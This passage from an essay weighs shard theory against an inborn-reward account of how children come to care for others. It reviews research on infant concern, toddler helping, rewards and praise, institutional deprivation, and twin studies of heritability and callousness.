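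Few researchers set out to test these predictions, and most measured behavior only loosely related to care, such as frowning or returning a dropped cup. Still, they have watched several hundred infants react to people who seem to be in pain.

### Concern in the first year

In Hoffman's theory, babies under a year old can't yet feel concern for others, because they don't understand that the distress they catch belongs to someone else. Researchers usually test for this understanding by secretly putting a red mark on a child's nose and seeing whether she touches her nose when shown a mirror, which children begin to do at around 18 months. An influential 1992 study by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues supported Hoffman by finding that concern and attempts to help developed along with self-recognition. The researchers collected reports from home of children's reactions to pretended pain, and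 tested their reactions to strangers at 18, 21 and 24 months (Paulus, Becher and colleagues, 2024, *When do children begin to care for others?*).

Later studies found signs of concern at much younger ages. *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011) reported modest concern before the first birthday, though in only 37 infants. In *Caring babies* (2020), Davidov, Paz and colleagues visited the same 165 Israeli infants at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. At each visit, the baby's mother pretended to hurt her finger, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and the baby watched a video of another infant crying. The adults acted out their pain for a minute without looking the baby in the eye. Coders scored the baby's concern from 0 to 3, based on signs such as a sad or sober expression while watching the person. For comparison, the mother also read aloud from a science textbook, and the baby saw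 a video of an infant babbling.

At three months, the babies averaged 0.64 for concern when someone was in distress and 0.25 when nobody was. At six months, the averages were 1.02 and 0.27. Most of the babies did not get upset themselves. Because the coders could hear the crying, the researchers also had someone score silent videos of six-month-olds without knowing what the babies were watching. The scores were similar.

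A three-month-old can't bring anyone a blanket, so she has never been rewarded with a smile for doing it. If these scores measure concern, that concern must come from something other than the rewarded comforting in Nora's story, and Byrnes's circuit would explain it better.

But a furrowed brow can also be a sign of surprise, and a mother yelping is more surprising than a mother reading a textbook. Paulus and colleagues therefore used a livelier comparison with 127 infants. The experimenter pretended to be in pain and, separately, laughed loudly over a book for a minute. They scored concern the same way, and at six months the babies scored only 0.17 higher for the crying adult than for the laughing one, compared with a gap of 0.75 at that age in the Israeli study. The studies differ in other ways too, but much of what looked like concern may be a reaction to any adult who suddenly gets loud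 and emotional.

Paulus's group found that babies' concern for a crying adult rose between 10 and 18 months, while their reaction to laughter did not. Until 18 months, a baby's reaction to her mother's pain did not predict her reaction to the experimenter's pain, which would be surprising if babies already had a general capacity for concern. Paulus's group concluded that concern emerges in the second year, but Davidov's group found some consistency in babies' reactions to different people from three months.

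A third study, *Early empathy development* (Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues, 2025), ruled out another explanation, that babies look worried because the adult is ignoring them. It tested 44 infants from villages in Uganda and 49 from the York area in England. In the control condition, the adult had the same pretend accident but stayed calm and unresponsive. At nine months, 25 of 82 infants looked concerned when their mother acted hurt, and only 3 of 80 did when she stayed calm. A calm mother is also quieter, so this doesn't answer the objection from the laughing adult.

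These results modestly support the idea of an inborn social reward. The gap of 0.17 at six months is small but statistically significant, and shard theory has no obvious explanation for it. But a baby who finds crying unpleasant may want the noise to stop without caring whether the crying person is better off. Paulus's group found that six-month-olds who scored higher for concern also tended to be more distressed themselves.

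Studies of newborns provide some evidence against the idea that babies dislike other people's crying because it resembles their own. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, note that newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, but not when they hear a recording of their own crying. If the resemblance were what upset them, their own cry should upset them most. However, they may be used to their own voices.

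One of Davidov's findings fits shard theory better than it fits the idea of an inborn response to distress. At three months, 69% of the babies smiled during at least one of the distress scenes. Some of them seemed confused or uneasy, but about 40% smiled at the victim as if to draw her into a friendly exchange. A baby who has learned that her smiles bring smiles back might well smile at an adult who stops responding, to get the reaction back. Shard theory expects her to start with that aim. But the babies who smiled in this way tended to show more concern, so the two responses don't seem to compete.

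### Comforting in the second year

Comforting is easier to interpret than a facial expression. None of the infants in Davidov's study comforted anyone at three or six months. The table shows the share who, at later ages, tried to comfort or help the person in pain.

| Where and at what age | Their mother | An experimenter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jerusalem, 12 months | 11% | 4% |
| Jerusalem, 18 months | 37% | 10% |
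| Rural Uganda, 9 months | 16% | not tested |
| Rural Uganda, 18 months | 37% | 12% |
| York, 9 months | 9% | not tested |
| York, 18 months | 25% | 7% |

Even at 18 months, most children did not comfort their own mother during the minute or so that she seemed to be in pain. In Jerusalem, those who did something most often gave or offered her an object, as Nora does with her blanket.

Both theories predict that comforting increases with age, because older children can walk, fetch things and remember what has helped before. Both can also explain why children comforted their mothers about three times as often as they comforted an experimenter. In shard theory, the mother's smiles and hugs built the habit of comforting, so it is strongest with her. In Byrnes's account, the mother counts as a friend and the experimenter hardly counts as one. Many 18-month-olds are also shy of strangers, which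 would explain the difference without either theory.

Facial concern didn't show the same difference. In Uganda and York, 18-month-olds showed similar amounts of concern for their mother and for the experimenter, and in Jerusalem infants were never more concerned for their mother. This is a slight problem for Byrnes, since his circuit should make a stranger's pain less unpleasant than a friend's. He could reply that a frown shows attention rather than displeasure. The finding fits shard theory, since a child might notice the stranger's pain and still have no habit of doing anything about it.

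In a study of 18-month-olds by Vreden and colleagues, 23 children comforted their mother and 7 comforted the experimenter, but none comforted both. If children that age had a general wish to relieve other people's pain, those who comforted their mother should also have been likely to comfort the experimenter. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce only about two children who comforted both, so finding none doesn't prove much, but it fits the idea that early comforting is tied to particular people.

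Turner expects shards to steer people towards whatever strengthens those shards, so a child who comforts people at 12 months should get smiles for it and comfort people more at 18 months. Davidov and colleagues found almost no relation between children's behaviour at the two ages (a correlation of 0.08), which counts slightly against shard theory. But only 21 children helped or comforted anyone at 12 months, and the researchers judged each child from two short scenes, so they could easily have missed a real connection.

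### What toddlers respond to

A child who learned from reactions should at first respond to visible signs rather than to how someone actually is. Vreden and colleagues' control condition provides a test. When 18-month-olds saw an adult bang a finger and stay calm, only three offered comfort, compared with 30 when the adult acted hurt. But an earlier experiment found that children of this age do comfort an injured adult who doesn't act as if in pain, so the question is still open. A child may also have sensibly concluded that someone who stays calm isn't hurt.

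Among the children who offered comfort, 77% of those in York did so before the adult said "Look, I hurt myself!", while 69% of those in Uganda did so afterwards. Perhaps the Ugandan children had learned to wait until someone asked for help, but only 30 children offered comfort across both places.

Young children's comforting doesn't always match the other person's feeling either. Paulus and colleagues describe an experiment with children of 16, 19 and 24 months in which only the oldest clearly comforted a sad person, and some of the younger ones tried to comfort an angry one. In another experiment, two-year-olds' expressions hardly differed between videos of crying babies and a video of white noise. These findings fit shard theory's claim that toddlers begin with rough responses to cues. They also fit Byrnes's account, because his echo needs only an association between another person's crying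 and being upset.

### Handing back the clothes pegs

Toddlers can help others with small practical problems. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. In one task, an adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing, and in another he bumped into a cupboard door with his hands full of magazines. Nearly all the children helped at least once, without thanks or a reward. They seldom picked up a peg that he had thrown down on purpose, so they weren't just tidying up.

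An 18-month-old in this experiment has already handed her parents hundreds of objects, and they have probably thanked her for many of them. Shard theory would expect her to do the same for a stranger who drops a peg. Many people took the result as evidence that helping is natural and doesn't need teaching, but the experiment can't show where her helpfulness came from.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a habit of helping built by thanks should weaken as a child keeps helping and gets nothing. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, a 2007 paper from the same research group, found that 18-month-olds' unrewarded helping did not fall significantly over repeated trials. The researchers then brought back 22 children who had helped at least once and put obstacles in their way. The children climbed over the obstacles to fetch the object, again without a reward. This is only weak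 evidence against shard theory's explanation, because a habit built over many months might not weaken noticeably in one morning.

In the obstacle experiment, the children fetched the object about as often when the adult wasn't reaching for it as when he was, which makes it less clear what they wanted. They may have learned in the first session that he liked getting his things back. Or they may have learned a game of fetching, which is the "hand things over" habit that rewards could strengthen in Nora.

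Real concern should also make a child willing to give something up. *Why help others?* describes an experiment in which toddlers of 18 and 30 months could bring a cold adult a blanket of their own. The original study, by Margarita Svetlova and colleagues in 2010, found that giving up something of their own was the hardest kind of help for both ages, though the review emphasizes that toddlers could do it. The 18-month-olds also needed clearer signals from the adult when the problem was a feeling rather than an object out of reach. We would expect this order if children first learn to complete other people's actions and only later come to care how they feel. This fits shard theory, but it would also fit children who were born with concern for others but were slow to understand feelings.

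### Toys, praise and wide pupils

In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello tested whether rewards make toddlers more helpful. Twenty-month-olds who helped an adult got a toy, praise or no response, and then had more chances to help. Those who had received toys helped less than the other two groups. Psychologists explain this as overjustification, in which someone rewarded for a thing she already liked doing starts to see the reward as her reason for doing it. In a later experiment, three-year-olds rewarded for sharing also shared less afterward.

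Shard theory can explain why the children who were given toys became less helpful, even though it holds that reward strengthens whatever led to it. The toy could have strengthened thoughts about toys instead of thoughts about the adult. If a child then hands over a pen expecting a toy and doesn't get one, the temporal-difference error is negative, and her tendency to hand things over weakens. The results for praise are harder to explain. If praise is one of the rewards that build care, it should have made the children more helpful than no response did, and it apparently did not. Perhaps the children were already so helpful that there was little room for improvement.

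The experiment also doesn't show how years of smiles affect a child's helpfulness. A toddler who gets 20 smiles a day has had about 12,000 by the age of 20 months, before she receives a few toys during one laboratory visit. The researchers changed only what happened that day, so the children who got no response may have helped because of their past rewards or in spite of them.

Promised rewards have a different effect. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites an experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. This shows that children like rewards, but a child who helps for a prize isn't showing care in the sense used here, so the result favors neither theory.

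Robert Hepach and colleagues (2012) studied two-year-olds' motives by measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help to get an object. Some children could help him, others watched someone else help, and the rest saw nobody help. The children's pupils were narrower after the adult got help than when nobody helped him, and it made little difference whether the child or someone else had helped.

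Jensen and colleagues conclude that toddlers have a genuine concern for other people's welfare. The result counts against the idea that two-year-olds help only to earn thanks, since a child who wanted thanks should have been less satisfied when someone else helped first. By this age, some children seem to want the other person's situation to change. Byrnes's theory and shard theory both allow for that. Byrnes would say the child feels relief when the adult's trouble ends. In shard theory, the signs that someone's trouble is over could have become rewarding because smiles and games usually follow them.

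It is also possible that the children simply wanted the interrupted action to finish. A child might find it unsatisfying to see a dropped object left on the floor, even if they felt no concern for the person who dropped it.

### Encouragement and insistence

The best experimental support for the shard story comes from slightly younger children. In 2017, Audun Dahl and colleagues gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months a series of chances to hand things to an adult. Half of the infants got encouragement and praise. Among infants under 15 months, those who were encouraged helped twice as often as those who were not, and they still helped more in several later trials after the encouragement had stopped. Older infants did not help more when encouraged.

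This is roughly what shard theory predicts. A friendly reaction made a new kind of behavior more common, and the effect outlasted the reaction. The lack of an effect on older infants makes sense if they had already learned to help at home. That lack of an effect also makes the 2008 result less surprising, because 20-month-olds would be well past the age at which praise made a difference. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system*, a 2024 review, reports that encouragement and praise early in the second year are also associated with more helping outside such experiments.

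However, encouragement both makes helping pleasant and tells an infant what to do. "Can you give it to me?" might help a 13-month-old understand the situation, and she might then remember it. She learned to hand over an object, but nobody tested whether she cared more about how the adult felt. Byrnes thinks children learn from reward too, so he has no reason to dispute the finding.

In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) studied 273 infants in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and northern England. When the infants were 16 months old, their mothers asked them to put three objects in a box. The researchers scored how serious and insistent each mother was, and how much she pleaded and explained. When the infants were 16 and 22 months old, an experimenter dropped cups and a bottle, reached for them, and never thanked the infants for returning them.

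Infants with more insistent mothers helped the experimenter more. Each extra point on the four-point insistence scale was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of helping. Pleading and explaining made no detectable difference in England, the only place where mothers did enough of it to test. Mothers who treated helping as an obligation therefore seemed to matter most. Insisting is not the same as smiling, though a mother who keeps asking until the cup is in the box may well be pleased when it gets there. The researchers only observed these families, so the more helpful infants may have differed in other ways. They also did not preregister the study.

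Differences between countries are harder for shard theory to explain. Vreden and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rural Ugandan mothers reported asking for, demonstrating and rewarding help less than English mothers did, yet the Ugandan infants were quicker to help and more likely to do so. Over 85% of the Ugandan mothers expected an 18-month-old to help in everyday life, compared with 35% of the English mothers. In the 2026 study, infants in rural Uganda again helped the experimenter most.

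If children became helpful mainly because adults rewarded them, we would expect the English infants to be ahead. A shard theorist could answer that an infant who does real work around the house has more chances to be useful, and that her family's reactions count as rewards even if her mother doesn't think of them that way. That is plausible, but it means we can't estimate a child's rewards by asking her mother.

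Obedience may partly explain why young children comfort others. In a study in Berlin and Delhi, 19-month-olds were more likely to comfort an upset adult if their mothers placed more importance on obedience. A child might bring a blanket because she thinks she is supposed to, which would look the same as concern to an observer.

### A ball, a storybook and a sensitive mother

In a 2014 study, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck found that rolling a ball back and forth with an adult for a few minutes made one- and two-year-olds more helpful. With other children, the adult sat nearby and chatted in a friendly way while the two played with separate balls. When the adult then dropped things, the children who had shared a ball were much more likely to pick them up. In a second experiment, sharing a ball with one adult made children more helpful towards another.

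A few minutes seem far too short to form a shard. The shared game more likely activated something the children already had. In shard theory, this could be a set of habits from playing with their parents. In Byrnes's account, the game could have made the adult seem more like a friend, though that doesn't explain well why the children also helped somebody they had not played with. The result shows that recent experience affects helping, but not where the underlying motive came from.

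Parents may also make children kinder by talking about feelings. *Be kind* (Thompson, 2017) describes research with 87 American 18-month-olds whose mothers looked through wordless picture books with them. Children whose mothers talked more about what the characters felt and needed were more likely to hand a stranger a dropped roll of tape, open a bin for someone with full hands, or share their crackers. Children whose mothers played with them more sensitively, by noticing and joining in with what interested them, were also more helpful. When a mother was less sensitive, talking about feelings seemed to make up for it.

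A mother who says "He's sad because he dropped his ice cream" might help her child form one of the concepts that Turner's outline requires. If so, the next smile the child gets for comforting someone could strengthen a thought about sadness as well as the act of patting. But such talk would be just as useful to a child with Byrnes's circuit, because she would also get better at recognizing sadness. The finding therefore supports the claim that children need to understand feelings, but it doesn't show how they come to care about them.

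The evidence on sensitive parents has the same limit. Malti and Speidel (2024), in *Development of prosociality and the effects of adversity*, say that children of warm and sensitive parents consistently help more later, and Paulus and colleagues found a link between mothers' sensitivity and children's concern for others in the second year. A sensitive mother probably smiles at the right moments, which would fit shard theory's explanation. But she also gives her child a model to copy, calms the child, and passes on her genes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how parents behave, as Dahl's team did for a few minutes in the laboratory.

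### Whether babies prefer helpers

For some years, the strongest evidence for inborn moral feeling seemed to come from a puppet show that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom presented to infants in 2007. In the show, a character tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

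If six-month-olds really like those who help others, they seem to value a stranger's wellbeing, which would be hard, though not impossible, to explain by rewards such as smiles and hugs. People have helped a baby throughout her first six months, so she could have learned to like anyone who behaves similarly. In any case, preferring helpers doesn't show that a baby wants to help.

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) offered a simpler explanation, that other things in the show could have attracted the infants, including the climber's cheerful bouncing when it reached the top with the helper. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which would show that they understood what the climber was trying to do.

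Replications then began to fail. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate a similar experiment in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped to open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

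The ManyBabies network ran a far larger test of the hill experiment, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported in 2025. It included 567 infants from 37 laboratories, aged about five and a half to ten and a half months. Overall, 49% chose the helper. When a lifeless object was on the hill instead, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

Whether infants prefer helpers is not fully settled. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), infants looked longer at a character that had returned a ball than at one that had not. The paper suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and that the story about returning a ball works better than the one about climbing a hill. Infants also had trouble judging a character that sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

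The large replication removes a seemingly good argument for inborn social motives, but it isn't evidence for shard theory. A baby could have Byrnes's circuit and still not care which of two wooden shapes she holds, particularly if the climber's face never triggered her inborn detectors.

### Children who grew up in institutions

The closest thing to an experiment on children who get few smiles and hugs is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a trial that began in 2001 in Romania, where institutions had few staff for many children. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes its design. The researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months. They drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families that the project had chosen and trained, and which would stay in the usual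 care. They also recruited 72 children from Bucharest who had always lived with their own families.

Because the researchers used a lottery to decide which children went to foster care, later differences between the foster children and the others are probably due to the foster care. This makes the trial much better evidence than the studies of sensitive mothers, which don't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

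The outcome closest to care is a set of traits that psychologists call callous-unemotional, including a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. In *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, Humphreys and colleagues gave the children's parents or carers a questionnaire about these traits when the children were 12. Children in the usual-care group were 7.2 times as likely as the foster children to score above the cut-off for a high level, but the groups' average scores did not differ significantly. Foster care may have mattered mainly for the few children at the extreme, or the choice of cut-off may have made the effect look larger than it was.

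The trial probably underestimates the effects of early deprivation. The foster children had spent much of their first two years in an institution. The researchers also had a policy of not interfering with the usual-care group, so many of those children moved into some kind of family as they grew up.

So a child's early care can affect whether she becomes callous, at least in some cases. Shard theory predicts this, since a child in a crowded institution would have received few smiles or hugs for anything she did. Byrnes's account can also explain it. A child who seldom had good experiences with other people might regard few of them as friends, and her inborn circuit would then give her little reason to mind their distress.

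In the trial, foster care had a stronger effect on boys than on girls. Among the boys, part of the effect seemed to come from how well their carers had responded to their distress when they were three and a half, but the carers' warmth did not explain it. If smiles and affection in general build care for others, warmth should have mattered too, so the response to distress seems to have been more important.

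Shard theory does not readily explain this, because Nora's rewards come when she comforts other people, not when they comfort her. The boys might have learned from their carers how to comfort someone, or what it is like when distress ends. They might also have learned to stay calm enough to pay attention to someone else who is upset. The lottery decided which boys went to foster families but not how the carers behaved, so it is also possible that carers found it easier to respond to boys who were already less callous.

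Deprivation might also weaken the learning process. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* studied the Bucharest children at about age 12. It argues that early deprivation disrupts associative learning (learning which things go together) and that this contributes to later depression and social problems. If so, some of these children would have learned less even from the smiles they did get. In shard theory, this would slow the growth of every shard, including any that favored other people. It would also slow the development of the learned predictors in Byrnes's account.

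## Inherited differences in care for others

Sensitive mothers may have kind children because of how they treat their children, or because they pass on genes that make children kind. In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, argued that shard theory underestimates the role of genes. He called it a relatively "blank slate" theory, meaning one in which a few rewards are inborn and people get the rest of their values from experience. In his view, every credible blank-slate theory has included some inborn rewards, since even the strictest behaviorists accepted that sugar is rewarding from birth.

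Miller's evidence came from behavior genetics, which compares relatives to estimate how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation, and growing up in the same family usually made very little difference. Miller also listed studies that found genetic influence on empathy, prosocial behavior, and political and religious values. The small effect of shared upbringing seems to be evidence against a theory in which a child's values form from their history of rewards.

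Miller also pointed out that genetic influence often grows with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thought shard theory implied the reverse, that genes matter most early on, when they set up a baby's rewards, and experience matters more later.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that comes from differences in their genes. The shared environment is whatever else makes children from the same family alike, such as their parents' income or general approach to raising children. The non-shared environment is whatever else makes them differ. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* gives the examples of an illness and a chance friendship. This category also includes measurement errors.

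Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins are, genes are the likely reason, unless people also treat identical twins more similarly in ways that affect the trait.

Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, studied 6,743 pairs of seven-year-old twins from England and Wales. Parents answered seven questions about callous-unemotional traits, the low guilt and low concern for others that researchers also measured in Bucharest. The scores of identical twins correlated at 0.65 and those of fraternal twins at 0.37. Since fraternal twins share half as much genetically, the gap between the correlations should be half the heritability:

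heritability = 2 × (0.65 − 0.37) = 0.56

shared environment = 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09

non-shared environment = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

The researchers' more careful model gave 0.59, 0.07 and 0.34. They also studied 598 American pairs aged 6 to 11 from poorer neighborhoods, where the correlations were 0.46 and 0.20. The same calculation gives a shared environment of −0.06, which is impossible, so the researchers set it to zero and estimated a heritability of 0.51.

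A heritability of 0.56 means that genetic differences account for 56% of the variation in callousness among the children studied, not that genes produced 56% of any one child's callousness. Suppose every child is born with the same smile detector, and none would ever care about anyone without it. The detector would add nothing to the heritability of care, because it doesn't differ between children. So we can't use heritability to learn how care develops in everyone, which is what Nora's story is meant to explain. A twin study within one country also can't detect the effect of anything common to the whole country, such as an expectation that toddlers help around the house.

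Parents could still affect how caring their children become even if the shared environment has little effect. If Nora had a twin brother and their father smiled more at her gifts than at his, the difference would count as non-shared environment. Shard theory gives a large role to such accidents, including what a child happened to be thinking when a parent smiled. But if affectionate parents generally raise caring children, that should also make twins more alike, and the British seven-year-olds show little sign of this. Perhaps nearly all the families gave their children enough affection, and only severe neglect, as in the Romanian institutions, makes a large difference.

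### Genes that set the rewards

Pope was surprised that Miller took shard theory for a blank-slate theory. He said he roughly expected genes to explain about half of the variation in any trait, including values, and he repeated this "half-and-half" guess on AXRP. He disagrees only about how genes have this effect. In his example, genes affect how rewarding sugar is, and a person who lives near ice cream learns to want it, so genes don't need to wire up a circuit that makes her want ice cream when she sees it. Genes can also influence what a baby attends to, how the parts of her brain are laid out and how noisy her neurons are, all of which affect what she learns. They can also act through learned predictors like those in Byrnes's account.

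Turner made a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though there was little selection pressure for algebra circuits. Genes may instead tune how well learning works in the brain regions that end up doing mathematics. Another participant in the discussion said that playing basketball is probably heritable mostly because height is.

Care could be heritable in the same indirect way. Pope thought the domestication of foxes could only have worked if the animals already varied in their inborn rewards. Suppose Nora was born finding hugs more rewarding than Sam does. The same number of hugs would strengthen her kind acts more than his. The resulting difference would count as genetic in twin studies, even though both children learned to care from experience.

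Byrnes explained why genetic influence might grow with age. A person may take years to find the way of living that best suits her inborn rewards. His example was a girl whose rewards incline her towards authoritarian ideas, but who can't adopt them before she has heard of them. Similarly, a two-year-old girl who loves company has little control over how much she gets, because her parents decide whom she sees. At fifteen she can choose sociable friends and a job at a summer camp, which give her far more practice at being kind. This seems a good answer to Miller, since under a theory based on inborn rewards we should expect their influence to build up over the years.

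Miller also objected to information inaccessibility itself. Genes build hearts and spines without access to the finished organ, so he saw no reason why they would need access to the idea of death to build a fear of it. Turner replied that evolution can favor people who avoid dying, but not by building a circuit that detects the thought of death. Miller thought this reply showed a failure of imagination about what genes can do. Heritability can't settle the disagreement because it measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, not how they produce those differences.

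### What the theory still rules out

This defense makes shard theory compatible with almost any level of heritability. Pope said that the theory doesn't strongly predict a particular level, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner asked Miller whether we would notice the difference between a world where evolution could select directly for an abstract fear of death and one where it couldn't. He meant that well-adapted animals aren't evidence against shard theory, but by the same reasoning they aren't evidence for it either.

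The theory still limits how genes can make one child more caring than another. They have to work through her rewards, her attention, her learning, her body or the way people treat her. If they work mainly through social rewards, children who inherit a tendency to care less should also respond less to hugs, smiles or praise, even before the difference in care appears. A strong inborn liking for smiles should also matter little to a child who hardly ever gets one. Byrnes would make much the same predictions about his sympathy reward, so confirming them would not show which account is right. And if researchers found that callous children respond normally to smiles, a shard theorist could still say that genes had affected their attention or learning instead. Such a finding could count against the theory only if its defenders had said in advance which route the genes take.

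### Kindness in twins

In 2008 Ariel Knafo and colleagues reported on 409 pairs of twins who, at four visits between 14 and 36 months of age, watched their mother and an experimenter pretend to be in pain. As the children got older, genetic effects on their empathy grew and the effects of the shared environment shrank.

Parents' ratings show the same trend over a longer period. Knafo and Plomin (2006) collected ratings for more than 9,000 pairs of British twins. At age two, genes accounted for about 32% of the variation in prosocial behavior and the shared environment for 47%. By age seven, the figures were 61% and 3%. In South Korea, mothers rated 514 pairs of twins aged two to nine. Genes accounted for 55% of the variation and the non-shared environment for the rest.

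The trend fits shard theory fairly well. A two-year-old gets most of her smiles and hugs at home, where her twin gets similar ones. By age seven, she also gets them from friends and teachers, who may treat the twins differently, and her inborn rewards have had more time to shape her.

How well these figures measure care depends on what mothers notice. For *The prosocial personality and its facets*, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) asked the mothers of 183 pairs of seven-year-olds about sharing, kindness, helping, social concern and empathic concern. Children who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. This may reflect a child's general disposition to be kind, or a mother's general opinion of her child.

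Genetic effects that appear in parents' reports can disappear when researchers observe children directly. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* contrasts parents' reports at age seven, which give heritabilities of 60 to 69%, with an experiment in which children aged seven to nine could compensate someone else. The experiment found no significant effect of genes or of the shared environment. A single task is a poor measure of how a child usually behaves, and the resulting error would hide a genetic effect. But parents' ratings could also exaggerate one, for instance if parents expect identical twins to have identical characters.

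A child's home may affect their understanding of feelings more than their desire to help. In *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019) tested how well seven-year-old twins recognized emotions from faces and voices. The 59 identical pairs were no more alike than the 113 fraternal pairs, so the researchers found no sign of heritability and attributed the twins' resemblance to their shared environment. If larger studies confirm this, families would differ in how well they teach the concepts that Turner's outline requires, while genes would have more influence on how a child uses them.

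### Callousness in twins

Researchers have also used twins to study the lack of care. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 pairs of British twins from age 7 to 16. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in children's starting levels of these traits, but only 43.6% of the differences in how those levels changed afterwards. So experience seems to matter more for how a child's callousness changes during these years than for how callous she is at seven, when she has already had seven years of experience.

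Genes may contribute more to antisocial behavior in children who are also callous. A table in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* includes results from an earlier study of seven-year-olds whose teachers had rated them as highly antisocial. Heritability was 0.81 for those with callous-unemotional traits and 0.30 for those without. The uncertainty ranges (0.50 to 1.12 and −0.10 to 0.70) overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller.

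Twin studies may overstate the role of genes. In *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, Viding, Price and colleagues (2013) compared the DNA of unrelated children, which avoids the assumptions behind twin studies. They estimated heritability at close to zero, although twins from the same sample gave a high estimate. The DNA method detects only the added-up effects of common genetic variants, so rare variants or combinations of genes could explain the gap. Or identical twins may be alike partly for reasons other than their genes.

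The label "callous-unemotional" covers more than a lack of care. *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits* (Henry, Pingault and colleagues, 2015) analyzed parents' answers about 5,092 pairs of 16-year-old twins. The model that best fitted those answers treated not showing emotion as partly separate from being callous and uncaring, so a boy who hides his feelings could get a fairly high score and still be kind.

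Children may also become callous for different reasons. Many researchers think that genes are the main cause in callous children with little anxiety, while anxious ones have adapted to mistreatment or other hardship. Tomlinson and colleagues found in both of their samples that the non-shared environment had a stronger influence on callousness in more anxious children. Their estimates for the British twins imply a heritability of roughly 87% at the lowest level of anxiety and 22% at the highest, though few children are that anxious. The rise in non-shared influence appeared in every version of their analysis, but the fall in genetic influence appeared only in some. They also had no data on mistreatment.

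### Whether callous children find company less rewarding

Shard theory needs evidence that genes affect care by changing rewards. Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner proposed a link of this kind in 2019. In their model, callous-unemotional traits develop in children who get little reward from social closeness and don't frighten easily. A child who doesn't enjoy being with people has less reason to seek them out, and so less chance to develop empathy and kindness. A child who isn't frightened by anger or punishment learns less from them about the harm she does. In shard theory's terms, the first child gets a weaker reward from hugs and smiles, and the second gets a weaker penalty from frowns and scolding.

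*Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* (Broussard, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 978 children from poor rural areas of the United States. Observers visited the children at home between the ages of 6 and 48 months and rated, among other things, how happy they were and how they responded to people. An experimenter also put on frightening masks. The researchers then trained an algorithm on 39 of these measures to predict how callous caregivers would rate the children at age seven. When tested on children it had not been trained on, the algorithm explained 2% of the variation in these ratings.

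In a simpler analysis, children who had responded less warmly to people were slightly more callous later. The link was specific to callousness, not conduct problems or inattention. A child one standard deviation below average in warmth scored about 1.4 points higher on a 72-point callousness scale. Fear made no detectable difference. Broussard and colleagues call this only modest support.

Most of the ratings were rough. A toddler who turns away from a visitor may be shy, which is nearly the opposite of fearless, and one who smiles all afternoon may be enjoying her toys rather than the company. Studies of more specific behavior, such as eye contact, affection and imitation, have found links between low sociability and later callousness, though most followed the children for only a year or two. All of these are signs of sociability, and none measures reward directly. A better test would resemble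 the experiment in which newborns sucked to hear their mother's voice. Researchers could measure how hard babies work for a smile or a touch, then see which of them grow up callous.

### Warm parents and shared genes

Callous parents tend to have callous children, which could be due to genes or upbringing. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021) studied 550 adolescent twins and found that parents with more psychopathic traits were harsher and less warm, and that their children were more callous. *Maternal psychopathic traits prospectively predict youth callous-unemotional traits* (Thomson and James, 2026) followed 99 adolescents with conduct disorder for a year and found a similar link between mothers' psychopathic traits and their children's callousness. In both studies, the parents who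 raised the children were usually their biological parents.

In 2018, Waller and colleagues compared the twins in 227 identical pairs aged 6 to 11 and found that the twin who got less warmth tended to be more callous. Genes can't explain that difference, but the more callous twin may have been harder to be warm to in the first place.

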